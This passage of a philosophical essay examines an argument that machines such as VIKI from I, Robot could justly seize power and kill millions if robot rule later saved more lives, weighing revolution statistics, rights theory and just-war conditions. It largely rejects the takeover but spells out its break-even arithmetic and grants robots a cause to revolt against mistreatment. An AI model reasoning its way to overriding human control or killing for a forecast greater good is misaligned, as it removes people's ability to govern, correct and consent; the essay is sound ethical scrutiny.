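The Chinese revolutionaries wanted to abolish the old ruling class as well as make the country richer. Land reform took property from landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution schools and universities closed or turned away children from these families. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines archival records with census and household surveys to trace what happened to the families.

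The policy worked for one generation. The children of the old elite earned 18% less a year than others their age, according to NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, a summary of the research. But the grandchildren, who grew up after the government had begun to tolerate inequality again, earn about 16% more than people from other families and have spent over 11% longer in education. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that the families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their networks of relatives had survived.

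If the killing of landlords was meant to end inherited advantage, it succeeded for only a few decades. The study does not rule out other benefits, since poor families may have gained land, schooling and health care even if the old elite's grandchildren later moved ahead of theirs. The study also can't include the families that the revolution wiped out entirely.

The Chinese Revolution's best claim to have saved lives is in health. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China with India, which had been similarly poor in the late 1940s. By the mid-1980s, about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Drèze and Sen estimated that the Chinese famine killed 29.5 million people. At that rate, India's extra deaths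 would equal the famine's toll about every eight years.

This is better evidence than Twain had when he compared the old order with the revolution. It also supports premise 1 of the argument for robot rule by showing how high baseline deaths can be in a country at peace.

China's lower death rate does little to show that the deaths there were worthwhile. China lowered it with vaccination, basic medical care in the villages, food rationing and mass schooling. The Great Leap Forward contributed nothing to these, and its famine interrupted the gains. Drèze and Sen thought the famine could become so large partly because China had no free press or opposition to force the government to change course. India had both and avoided famine on that scale after independence, but its press and opposition did little about the slower deaths from ordinary hunger and disease.

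Health could also improve without one-party rule. Drèze and Sen pointed to Kerala, a state in southern India where people lived about as long as in China. Kerala had invested in schools and clinics, and its voters could remove the government. In the 1950s, Taiwan transferred farmland to tenants without killing the landlords, whom it paid in bonds and company shares. Its rulers were dictators who had lost the Chinese civil war, and they acted partly out of fear of another revolution, so violence elsewhere may have helped bring about the reform.

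### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Case studies of single countries do not show how often revolutionaries could have won without killing. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its whole aim within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result.

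Chenoweth and Stephan found that 53% of mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attributed the difference mostly to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army. Soldiers are also less willing to shoot at large crowds that include their relatives and neighbours. Countries were much more likely to be democracies five years after a successful nonviolent campaign than after a successful violent one. Nearly all campaigns for secession failed, whatever method they used.

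Critics think the comparison makes nonviolence look more effective than it is. People often take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, so violent campaigns may face harsher governments from the start. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for the type and strength of the government and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but such measures are crude. The threshold of 1,000 participants may also exclude failures. If the police arrest the organisers of a peaceful movement in its first week, the movement never gets into the data.

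Critics also point out that many campaigns labelled "nonviolent" included riots, arson or fights with the police. In a 2018 article, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that such unarmed violence was common in movements for democracy and was associated with political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the original data had left out relevant campaigns, and that campaigns with some unarmed violence did about as well as peaceful ones. These findings weaken the case for strict nonviolence, but they do not support mass killing, because throwing stones at police is very different from fighting a civil war.

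Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. By Chenoweth's own count in a 2020 article, fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 65% in the 1990s. Governments have learned to wait out demonstrations, and movements that organise online can draw large crowds before they have built an organisation. But the success rate of violent campaigns fell further, to about 8%, so the relative advantage of nonviolence grew.

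If a violent revolution saves lives only when it wins, and it has a 26% chance of winning, a victory has to save almost four lives for every life lost in the attempt to break even on average. At 8%, it has to save more than 12. This calculation favours revolution, because Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success once it had achieved its political aim, whatever the new rulers did afterwards. Nobody knows whether machines would win more often than guerrillas, but a defender of robot rule who cites revolutions as precedents has to accept their success rate or explain why it does not apply.

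### Gains that needed the killing

The best precedents are wars against an army or a slave system that was already killing people. For Haiti, one can try to estimate how long the gain took to offset the deaths. The historian Laurent Dubois estimates that 5 to 6% of the slaves in Saint-Domingue died each year, while births replaced only about 3%. With roughly 500,000 slaves, deaths exceeded births by at least 10,000 a year, and planters made up the shortfall by buying more people from Africa. If independence prevented 10,000 deaths a year, it took 15 years to offset the low count of 150,000 deaths in the revolution and 35 years to offset the high count of 350,000.

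Guadeloupe, another French colony in the Caribbean, is a fair guide to what would have happened if the revolution in Saint-Domingue had failed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, largely because of the uprising, and in 1802 Napoleon sent troops to regain control of both places. The troops lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804, but they won in Guadeloupe, where slavery returned and lasted until 1848. That was 44 years after Haitian independence, longer than either break-even time. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the revolution saved more lives than it took, and slaves who could not vote or lawfully refuse to work had few other ways to free themselves. Neither argument justifies the massacre of several thousand French colonists in 1804, after the revolutionary army had already won.

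The American Civil War also freed about 4 million people, nearly six for every person who died, and that gain probably required fighting, at least at the time. The war looks much worse if only lives are counted. Slaves in the United States died young, but births outnumbered deaths, unlike in Saint-Domingue. Brazil abolished slavery by law in 1888 without a civil war. If the United States had waited as long, slavery there would have lasted another 23 years. Most people who approve of the war think this would have been intolerable for reasons other than the number of deaths.

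For the countries that resisted Germany in the Second World War, the alternative to fighting was conquest. German officials who planned the invasion of the Soviet Union expected tens of millions of people there to starve so that Germany could have their food. The case for fighting hardly depends on weighing deaths against later lives, because those who fought were protecting people alive at the time. But that case does not cover everything the Allies did in the war. Acts such as the bombing of cities would each need a separate defence.

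The American Revolution, one of the most widely admired, is a harder case. Canada and Australia gained self-government from Britain gradually and without a war of independence, so Americans would probably have got it too, though they would have had to wait, perhaps until the middle of the 19th century. Britain may have been more willing to grant self-government elsewhere because it had lost in America. But Britain was not killing large numbers of colonists in peacetime, so the revolution probably did not save lives on balance.

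Stalin's collectivisation, the Great Leap Forward and the rule of the Khmer Rouge were attempts to remake a society. Soviet industry and Chinese health care improved despite the worst of the killing, but a gain is hard to find in Cambodia. The benefit of such projects depends on new institutions that nobody has tried on that scale, and if they fail, the rulers can blame saboteurs and kill more people. By contrast, the killing in a war can stop when the enemy army surrenders, and freeing slaves benefits them at once.

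Defenders of robot rule promise that it would end wars and murders, as a defensive war ends an invasion. But the machines would also have to run the economy and enforce laws for decades before premise 4 came true. In that respect they would resemble the planners more than the armies that defeated Germany.

### Choosing only the successes

People who justify a revolution by pointing to past ones tend to remember those that won. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed 20 million people or more between 1850 and 1864. Its leader, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, promised a heavenly kingdom in which everyone would share the land. The imperial government crushed the rebellion. Few people outside China have heard of it, and people don't cite it as proof that early deaths are worth a better future, although its followers also hoped for one.

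Counting only the successful revolutions can greatly overstate how many lives revolutions save for each life they take. Suppose ten revolutions kill 1 million people each, two of them later save 4 million lives each, and the other eight save nobody. Someone who remembers only the two successes will conclude that revolutions save four lives for every life they take, but the ten together killed 10 million people and saved 8 million.

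Opponents of revolution can make the opposite mistake by listing only Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge, which leaves out Haiti and the peaceful revolutions of 1989 in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Both sides can easily overlook reforms that headed off a revolution, because there was no uprising to remember. Britain extended the vote in 1832 amid riots and fear of worse, and nobody knows how many people would have died if Parliament had refused.

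The precedents people usually cite are famous partly because they turned out well. A fairer test would include every attempt that looked similar at the start, however it turned out. No complete list of such attempts exists. Chenoweth and Stephan's data come closest, but they record who won, not how many lives the winners saved or took over the next 50 years.

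## Whether some people may be killed for the benefit of others

Even if the forecasts are right, and the takeover kills 50 million people but robot rule later saves several times as many, premise 5, that it is right to bring about some deaths to prevent a greater number, would still need a defence. Mukerji calls VIKI's sacrifice of some people for the greater good "obviously unacceptable", but does not say why. Grau starts from a case in which a doctor could save five people by killing one healthy person, who is lonely and unhappy, and taking his organs. The five would go on to enjoy and create more happiness than he ever could. Killing him seems right by utilitarian standards, but most people are appalled by the idea.

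Utilitarians often reply that the story leaves out side effects. If people learned that doctors did this, they would stay away from hospitals, and more of them would die. That is probably true, but few people think the killing would become acceptable if the doctor could keep it secret. The reply also creates a problem for defenders of robot rule, because machines could not keep 50 million deaths secret, and the people they ruled would have good reason to fear being killed too.

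Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Optimization, Utilitarianism, and AI*, a chapter of their book *Digital Humanism*, use a similar case against VIKI. Doctors must do everything they can for a badly injured young motorcyclist, even if his death would provide organs for several other patients. A judge may not convict someone he believes to be innocent, however many crimes the conviction would deter. They call the principle behind these cases non-comparability and also apply it to property, so that nobody may take something from one person because a poorer person would benefit more. If that also applied to governments, it would rule out taxes that pay for other people's hospitals, which many of VIKI's critics support. The principle is much more plausible when it covers only killing.

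### Separate lives and limits on action

The usual explanation of what the doctor does wrong is the separateness of persons. According to this objection, a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another, because no single life contains both. The American philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but Rawls thought that utilitarians wrongly apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one large person.

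Nozick made the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People who endure pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later benefit from it themselves, but when a government sacrifices someone for the good of society, only other people benefit. The victim "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and Nozick thought that nobody may force it on him, least of all a state that claims his allegiance. VIKI would claim the allegiance of everyone who survived the takeover, including the relatives of the dead.

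The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that Rawls and Nozick dismiss utilitarianism too easily. A utilitarian does not have to believe that society is a giant person. He can say that it is rational to reduce harm wherever it occurs, and that a trip to the dentist is a case in which only one person is affected. To answer him, Rawls and Nozick need to argue that gains and losses add up only within a life. Even that would show only that nobody is obliged to make the sacrifice, not that other people do wrong by imposing it, and the entry does not find Nozick's case for this further step compelling. The gap is less worrying for killing than for taxes, because a dead person cannot share in any later benefit, while a taxpayer may use the hospital one day.

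A defender of the takeover might count rights violations as well as deaths, and argue that robot rule would reduce the total by preventing enough murders. Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will kill people and burn part of a town unless someone punishes a man known to be innocent. Punishing him would minimise rights violations, but Nozick thought it would still be wrong. He regarded rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. On this view, nobody may kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing three.

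Many people find this paradoxical, because someone who thinks killing is terrible should apparently want as little of it as possible. Nozick answers that the right not to be killed expresses people's status as beings whom others may not use, and does not exist to keep the number of killings low. He thinks nobody would have that status if a good enough overall outcome could cancel it. A utilitarian will probably reply that the murderer's three victims had the same status and that it did not help them.

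Later in the book, Nozick weakens his view by allowing people to violate some rights without consent if they fully compensate the victims. But nobody can compensate the dead, so this exception would not excuse any of the transition deaths.

### Killing and letting die

The break-even formula gives the same weight to a death the machines cause and a death from another cause that they could have prevented. Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even when the outcome is the same. If they are right, preventing slightly more deaths than the takeover causes is not enough to justify robot rule.

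Nozick described a strict version of the distinction, in which people who fail to provide something essential violate nobody's rights. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued for a more moderate version in 1967, in which people have duties to help others but stronger duties not to harm them. Suppose one patient needs all of a doctor's supply of a drug, while five others need a fifth each. In Foot's view, the doctor may give the drug to the five and let the one die, but may not kill someone to save the five.

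In 1975, James Rachels used two cases to attack the distinction between killing and letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. But both men want the boy dead, and people who leave humans in charge need not want anyone to die. So letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but it need not always be.

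In a famous case by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn the trolley. A common explanation is that she diverts an existing danger, whereas the transplant doctor creates a new one and needs the victim's body for the rescue. The machines would not need anyone's body, and deaths from a power grid failure would be a side effect. But the takeover would be a new danger, and the machines would kill resisters in order to win. Someone can therefore approve of turning the trolley and still reject the takeover.

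Utilitarians have a better reply when the one who lets people die is a government. A passer-by can say that saving strangers is somebody else's job, but a ruler can't. Two American law professors, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, made this argument about the death penalty in 2005. They argued that a government always chooses between policies, so sparing murderers is as much a decision as executing them. If each execution prevented 18 murders, as one study had estimated, a government that refused to carry out executions would be answerable for the victims. (Other economists showed that such estimates were extremely sensitive to the choice of data and method.)

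This argument is convincing about what governments owe their citizens. A ruler who lets people starve while the granaries are full is responsible for their deaths. The argument is less convincing about the means a government may use. The transplant doctor also has a duty to the five patients, but still may not kill someone to fulfil it. Machines that have not yet taken power are also not rulers, so they can't use a ruler's duties to justify killing people to take power. VIKI has a slightly better claim because, as it reminds Calvin, humans made robots responsible for their safety. But making someone responsible for your safety, as when you hire a bodyguard, does not permit them to kill other people to protect you.

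### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The economist John Harsanyi offered utilitarians a way to answer the charge that they ignore the separateness of persons. He imagined someone who has to choose how society will work without knowing which of its members she will be. Harsanyi published this idea before Rawls made his own version famous, and later used it to argue against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975).

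If a society has n members whose levels of well-being are u₁, u₂ and so on, someone with an equal chance of being any of them can expect

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the average. A rational person would therefore choose the society with the highest average, even if she cared only about herself. If the population is fixed, that is also the society with the greatest total, so she would choose as a utilitarian does. Nobody has to merge separate people into one, because she thinks only about her own prospects.

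In the transplant case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the doctor does nothing and a 1 in 6 chance if the doctor kills, so she would want the doctor to kill. Whether she would also want the takeover depends on who she might be. In the invented example, the takeover kills 0.625% of the people alive at the time, and robot rule later saves about 0.5% of them, as well as people born afterwards. If she knew she would be alive at the takeover, she would refuse. If robot rule saved 5 million lives a year, her chance of being saved would rise to 2.5%, and she would accept. Harsanyi's argument therefore doesn't settle whether people born later should count.

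Rawls also imagined people choosing behind what he called a veil of ignorance, but he denied that they should assume equal chances. A handout from Pomona College quotes him as saying there seem to be "no objective grounds" for this assumption. He thought that people who had no reliable probabilities and a great deal to lose should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would never cross a street, because a car might hit her.

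Maximin gives little reason to oppose the takeover either. The worst outcome might be an early death under either order, in a war under human rule or in the takeover under robot rule. If survival is all that matters, maximin ranks the two equally. Rawls gave priority to basic liberties, so he would have had other grounds for objecting. A more moderate form of caution, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the odds, would also favour whichever order offered the lower chance of an early death. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of utilitarianism with this kind of caution. Weithman (2024), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that her version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

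The dispute is about that assumption. No one has a literal chance of being somebody else, so the equal odds are a way of saying that everyone matters equally. Defenders of rights agree that everyone does, but they deny that others may treat a person as if she had placed a bet and lost. Rawls similarly argued that people should not agree to terms they could not keep if things went badly. A woman who learned that the machines were about to kill her would not accept her death just because the odds had once looked good.

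The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon did not use a veil of ignorance. On his test, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He calls this approach contractualism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it quotes the full definition. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* explains that well-being still matters to Scanlon, but only because it gives individuals grounds for accepting or rejecting a principle. Scanlon first set out this view in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), which also contains a chapter by Harsanyi. Scanlon argued that what a gambler would choose for herself may differ from what every person could accept, because someone who knows that she will lose may have good reason to object.

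Scanlon's test does not settle the transplant case on its own. The healthy person can object to a rule that lets the doctor kill him, but each of the five patients can object to a rule that lets them die, and each has just as much to lose. Scanlon also thought that numbers can break the tie when a rescuer can save only one of two groups. If only the size of the loss counted, the test would favor saving the five. To protect the healthy person, Scanlon has to say that killing is worse than letting die, so his theory depends on that distinction and can't replace it.

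### Known victims and shared risk

In two hypothetical takeovers, robots kill 50 million people, and their rule then saves 5 million lives a year. In the first, the machines know who will die, because they have to cut off the electricity in a region whose 50 million inhabitants cannot survive without it. In the second, everyone alive has the same 0.625% chance of being killed, much as everyone runs the same risk in Bostrom's calculation.

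Harsanyi's argument gives the same answer in both cases, because someone behind the veil has a 0.625% chance of being a victim either way. This is hard to accept, because the people in the region face certain death so that others can be safer, and they can object in advance. On Scanlon's test, each of them seems to have a much stronger objection to the takeover than anyone elsewhere has to missing a small reduction in risk. A defender can correctly reply that some people elsewhere will also die without a takeover. Much therefore depends on whether an objection is weaker when nobody yet knows who will be able to make it.

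When everyone shares the risk equally, each person can weigh it against her own gain. Saving 5 million lives a year among 8 billion people lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by 0.0625 percentage points, so after ten years it makes up for a 0.625% risk of dying in the takeover. If the benefit is spread evenly, a person gains only if she can expect to live longer than this break-even time. Most people in their twenties would gain, and most people over 90 would lose. At 1 million lives saved a year, the break-even time is 50 years, and most people over 40 would lose even though everyone faced the same risk.

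In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), the British philosopher John Harris imagined a permanent system in which, whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Everyone's chance of a long life goes up, but most people recoil from the idea. One reason may be that everyone shares the risk only until the computer picks someone. After that, the doctors have to kill a particular person who gains nothing from dying.

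The philosopher Johann Frick has argued that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, not only in advance. Vaccinating everyone can pass this test despite a tiny risk of death, because whenever a doctor gives an injection, the evidence suggests it is good for the patient. The survival lottery fails the test, and so would a takeover in which robots shot people who resisted. Shared risk could excuse at most the accidental deaths, and Nozick would object even to those if nobody had consented to the risk.

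### How many lives would be enough

Few people think the right not to be killed is absolute. Many would reluctantly accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million. Nozick mentions in a footnote that it might be permissible to break side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Threshold deontology is the view that rights rule out killing for the greater good unless enough lives are at stake. The legal philosopher Michael S. Moore compared the threshold to a dam that holds back water until it rises over the top.

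The best moral argument for VIKI depends on its forecast being correct. If humanity would otherwise destroy itself and only a takeover can prevent that, 8 billion lives are at stake against 50 million, a ratio of 160 to 1. The 50 million would also die without a takeover, whereas the transplant doctor's victim would have lived if left alone.

Some people deny that it is permissible to kill people who are about to die anyway. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane to protect people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they had only minutes to live. It also doubted that officials could be sure enough of the facts in time, whereas VIKI would have to be sure of what humanity was going to do over years or decades.

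If the danger is only probable, the answer depends on where the threshold is. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction comes to about 9.5% over a century, or roughly 760 million expected deaths. Even a takeover that removed the danger completely would prevent only about 15 expected deaths for each person it killed. That would meet a threshold of 10 lives saved for each life taken, but not a threshold of 20. For ordinary baseline deaths, the threshold multiplies the break-even time. In the invented example, a threshold of 10 to 1 raises it from 50 years to 500, and 100 to 1 raises it to 5,000.

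Any particular threshold is very hard to defend. If it is 1,000, killing one person is permissible to save 1,000 people but murder to save 999. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out that, with 999 people in danger, someone could apparently make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. Defenders of thresholds can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges, such as the one between a child and an adult. This is a fair reply to the charge that the view is arbitrary, but people who build a machine to apply a threshold would probably still have to give it a number.

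### When the killer is a machine

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that utilitarianism undermines people's integrity because it requires them to set aside the commitments that make them who they are. He imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". Grau suggests that Spooner has a similar complaint about the robot that saved him, and is angry that it made a calculation at all.

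Grau also considers whether the robot calculated badly, since the girl probably had more years left than Spooner. But her chance of survival was 11% and his was 45%, so she would have needed about four times as many years left for her rescue to offer more expected years of life. Grau mentions her capacity for joy and her family's grief too, but he thinks it is a stretch to read the case as a miscalculation.

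Grau finds Williams's objection powerful against human utilitarians but doubts that it carries much weight against machines, since whether a robot has personal commitments is largely up to its makers. He thinks it might even be wrong to give a robot such commitments and then require it to put them aside for the greater good. This seems right, but it is not entirely reassuring. Camus's Kaliayev held back his bomb because he saw two children in the carriage. A robot without such feelings would have no inner conflict, but it would also lack what stopped Kaliayev from killing the children.

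The objection on behalf of the victims is just as strong against a robot as against a human being, since a violation of rights, as Grau puts it, "is a violation nonetheless". He therefore rejects robots that would treat people as utilitarianism requires, and adds that such a robot would not be a suitable adviser for people whose acts affect others. But he would let robots be utilitarians among themselves. If they could feel but had no individual identity, it would make sense for them to sacrifice one robot for the good of the rest. Sonny, who has a strong sense of self, would be an exception. On this view, VIKI treats people in a way that would be appropriate only for its own robots.

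Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also condemn VIKI, but they object to more than utilitarianism. Engineers can change how such a machine values outcomes and how likely it thinks they are, after which it chooses the action with the highest expected value. The two authors argue that this is unacceptable whether the machine maximises happiness, profit or the preservation of nature, because it judges acts only by their consequences. (They also write that the film's robots shoot people who fight back, whereas Grau says that the audience sees no one killed. Their argument needs only VIKI's statement that some humans must be sacrificed.)

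An engineer might try to avoid this by giving infinite negative weight to any killing that the machine itself commits, so that no number of rescues could outweigh it. Nozick considered this kind of device in a footnote and called it "gimmicky". It would also paralyse the machine, because even driving an ambulance carries a small chance of killing someone, and a small chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. A limit on killing would work better as a separate rule about which actions the machine may consider, though its designers would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

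Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that VIKI cannot think morally because it is only a software system. Their other arguments do not support this. Hobsbawm was human, and he accepted a similar trade. If he was wrong, VIKI is wrong for the same reasons, which have nothing to do with its being a machine.

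## What a just revolution requires, and whether robot rule could meet it

Most people who approve of a revolution think it met certain conditions, and saving more lives than it took is at most one of them. Just-war theory, which covers when people may go to war and how they may fight, has the most detailed list of such conditions. Whoever starts a war needs a just cause and rightful authority, which means being entitled to act for the people in whose name they fight. The war's good must outweigh its harm (proportionality), and no less harmful means could achieve the same aim (necessity). The war should also have a reasonable chance of success, and separate rules limit whom the fighters may attack. On the usual view, a war that fails any one of these conditions is unjust, however well it meets the others.

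Philosophers developed the list mainly for wars between states. In *The Ethics of Revolution and Its Implications for the Ethics of Intervention*, Buchanan (2013) wrote that recent just-war theorists had not yet explicitly extended it to revolutions. The philosopher Jonathan Parry considers this an oversight. In *Civil War and Revolution* he cites a study in which only 7 of the 118 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2004 were wars between states. According to Johnson, Norman Geras had already argued that if self-defence, freedom and throwing off an oppressor can justify a war, they can justify a revolution too.

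### A tyranny that nobody can reform

Buchanan's standard target for a just revolution is what he calls a Resolute Severe Tyranny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revolution, this is a regime that persistently violates some of the basic human rights of large parts of the population, is wholly undemocratic, and resists every attempt at reform. Slavery in Saint-Domingue fits this description well.

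Human government as a whole does not give a machine just cause for revolution. It consists of about 200 states, and a worldwide takeover would overthrow Denmark's government along with North Korea's. A machine might have just cause in North Korea, where people can't vote their rulers out or protest safely, but not in Denmark, where people can replace their government at the next election.

A flawed government that people can reform doesn't meet Buchanan's definition, even if many of its citizens die early. India's extra deaths compared with China in the 1980s gave it a strong reason to change its policies, but not a good reason to abolish elections.

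VIKI could reply that it is defending people from attack, so it does not need to show that they live under a tyranny. If humanity were about to destroy itself, preventing that would be a just cause, but only for using force against the people about to cause the disaster, such as a government preparing a nuclear attack. Most of the people who died in a worldwide takeover would have threatened nobody.

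It also matters whether the machines belong to the society they overthrow. Renzo, in *Revolution and Intervention*, describes a common view on which ordinary oppression may permit people to rebel, but only something on the scale of genocide permits foreign armies to invade on their behalf. The political theorist Finlay, in *Assisting Rebels Abroad*, ranks the options. Ideally, a people's own government protects their rights. If it fails and there is no peaceful route to change, competent leaders from the same society should rebel. Foreigners may step in only if a rebellion has failed or probably would.

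If machines count as outsiders, they come last in Finlay's ranking. They could perhaps stop a genocide if nobody else was able to, but this would give them no cause to govern a neighboring country.

### Robots that rebel because people mistreat them

Robots that rebelled on their own behalf would have a much better cause. Suppose engineers built machines with minds like ours, and the owners worked them without rest and scrapped them when they wore out. If such machines had the moral standing of persons, they would be slaves, with the same reason to revolt as the slaves of Saint-Domingue. Their owners would have a strong incentive to deny that they were persons, because a robot that needed wages and time off would be worth much less to them. Engineers could try to build robots that never resented their position, but if those robots were persons, this would be hardly better than enslaving any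 other person.

The robots would also be fighting for themselves, so nobody could accuse them of claiming to represent people who had never asked for their help. But their grievance would justify only the force they needed to get free, and only against those who kept them enslaved. Punishing all of humanity would be unjust because it would include children and people who had campaigned for robots' rights. Čapek's robots kill everyone except one man, which no mistreatment could excuse. Being enslaved would entitle robots to live without a master, but it would not entitle them to rule humans.

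Slave revolts are among the best precedents for premise 6, but they support a rebellion by enslaved robots far better than a takeover for humanity's benefit. VIKI doesn't complain of mistreatment, so it can't defend its takeover on those grounds.

### Weighing lives against political rights

A war with a just cause can still be wrong if it does too much harm. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that political rights, such as the right to vote, are so much less urgent than the rights to life and limb that a war fought only for political rights would be disproportionate. Parry has a similar intuition about an imagined case in which an oppressed group could press a button and instantly have a working state of its own. The regime has denied the group self-government, but without bloodshed. Pressing the button would kill 5,000 of the regime's soldiers and police and 1,000 civilians. Parry is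 inclined to think that pressing it would be wrong, even though success is certain.

If robots seized power without killing anyone, this would seem to help their case, because they would be taking away political rights to save lives. It would even count against human resistance, since people who started a bloody war to get their votes back would be doing what Norman and Rodin condemn. But the takeover in the argument kills many people, so the lives it would save have to be weighed against the lives it would take, and the loss of political rights is a further harm.

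How much the loss of self-government counts against a takeover depends partly on Jeff McMahan's answer to this kind of objection. He argues that violations of less urgent rights add up, so that if enough people suffer them, they can outweigh a smaller number of deaths. A worldwide takeover would end self-government for everyone who has it. If 8 billion people each suffered a loss equal to 1/160 of a death, the total would equal another 50 million deaths, and the hypothetical takeover would need 100 years to break even instead of 50. Nobody knows the right fraction, and billions of people have few political rights to lose. Still, defenders of robot rule who add up small gains in safety across billions of people can't consistently refuse to add up these losses too.

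Responsibility for the fighting may matter too. Another reply in the encyclopedia's entry is that a regime which denies people political rights implicitly threatens them with force if they claim those rights. If people claim them and the regime attacks, the regime is responsible for the escalation, and the people may defend themselves. The same would be true of robots that imposed a curfew and hurt people who broke it.

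Parry also discusses John Gardner's argument that a police officer who unjustly harms someone wrongs them more gravely than an ordinary citizen would, much as a parent who attacks their child wrongs the child more gravely than a stranger would. People who buy a household robot trust it to keep them safe. If Gardner is right, being unjustly killed by that robot would be worse than being killed just as unjustly by a stranger, and the takeover would be less likely to meet the proportionality requirement.

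Human rebels often struggle to meet the proportionality requirement because they have to build an army from nothing. They may force people to join, the regime responds with force, and the violence grows. The American colonists avoided some of this because they already had legislatures where they could choose leaders and settle disputes. Russia's rival factions had no such institutions and fought one another. A computer that already controlled millions of robots would need no recruits and could probably keep order afterwards. This is an advantage over guerrillas, although the human resistance might still split into rival militias.

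### People who refuse to be protected

Parry also thinks that a person's refusal can change what counts as proportionate. In one of his cases, Agatha is sawing through the cable of a lift to kill Victor, who is inside. A passer-by, Richie, can save him by shooting her, but Victor believes in non-violence and refuses the help. Parry thinks it would be wrong for Richie to shoot.

Now put four other people in the lift, and suppose that they refuse help while Victor wants it. Richie may shoot, because the four have no right to decide whether Victor lives. But if Richie has only a grenade, which would also kill an innocent bystander, the refusals matter again. Saving five people might justify the bystander's death, but saving Victor alone would not. Parry concludes that people who refuse protection remove their own interests from the calculation. (The encyclopedia's entry attributes a stricter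 view to him, on which interests count only if the people who have them consent. In *Civil War and Revolution*, it is refusal that removes them.)

The effect on robot rule depends on who can refuse. In the invented example, suppose again that everyone saved at first was alive at the takeover, and that this group's share of the prevented deaths falls evenly to zero over 80 years. If half of the people alive at the takeover refused the machines' protection, the takeover would break even after about 70 years instead of 50. If all of them refused, it would never break even on the person-affecting view, but it would still do so after 90 years on the impersonal view, because people who have not been born can't refuse.

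It would be strange if machines could override everyone alive by appealing to people who do not yet exist. If people's refusal only subtracts from the benefits, a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. Parry also thinks that some rights, such as a people's right to govern itself, belong to a group, and that nobody may go to war for such a right without the group's authorisation, which usually means the consent of a majority.

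Renzo reports that Buchanan thinks outsiders may sometimes intervene without the consent of the people they are helping, because people under a severe tyranny may be too frightened to say what they want, or may know only what the regime tells them. Renzo replies that people who cannot exercise a right still have it, so outsiders should consider what those people would have chosen. Whoever is right about tyrannies such as North Korea, Buchanan's point does little to support VIKI's case in Chicago, where people can speak freely and the ones it talks to refuse consent.

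### Advice, treaties and a voluntary handover

A revolution is necessary only if nothing less harmful would work. According to the encyclopedia's entry, existing institutions must be so bad, and so resistant to reform, that people have to replace them. Even citizens without a vote may have other options, such as strikes and civil disobedience, and nonviolent campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones. Parry adds that it is especially hard to claim that revolution is a last resort in liberal democracies, where groups can usually press their demands legally.

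Machines wise enough to govern would have more options than most rebels. They could publish their forecasts and the evidence behind them, so that people could check and act on them. They could inspect missile silos and laboratories for governments that do not trust one another, which might make possible treaties that have failed for lack of inspectors. They could also go on strike, starting with the arms factories. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century, and governments on both sides of the Cold War cooperated to eradicate it without any of them taking power over the others.

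Machines that still wanted to govern could ask people for permission. One country might vote to try robot rule for ten years, while keeping the right to end it, and other countries could see whether fewer people died there. Asimov's Machines gained power in a similar way, because the world government trusted them.

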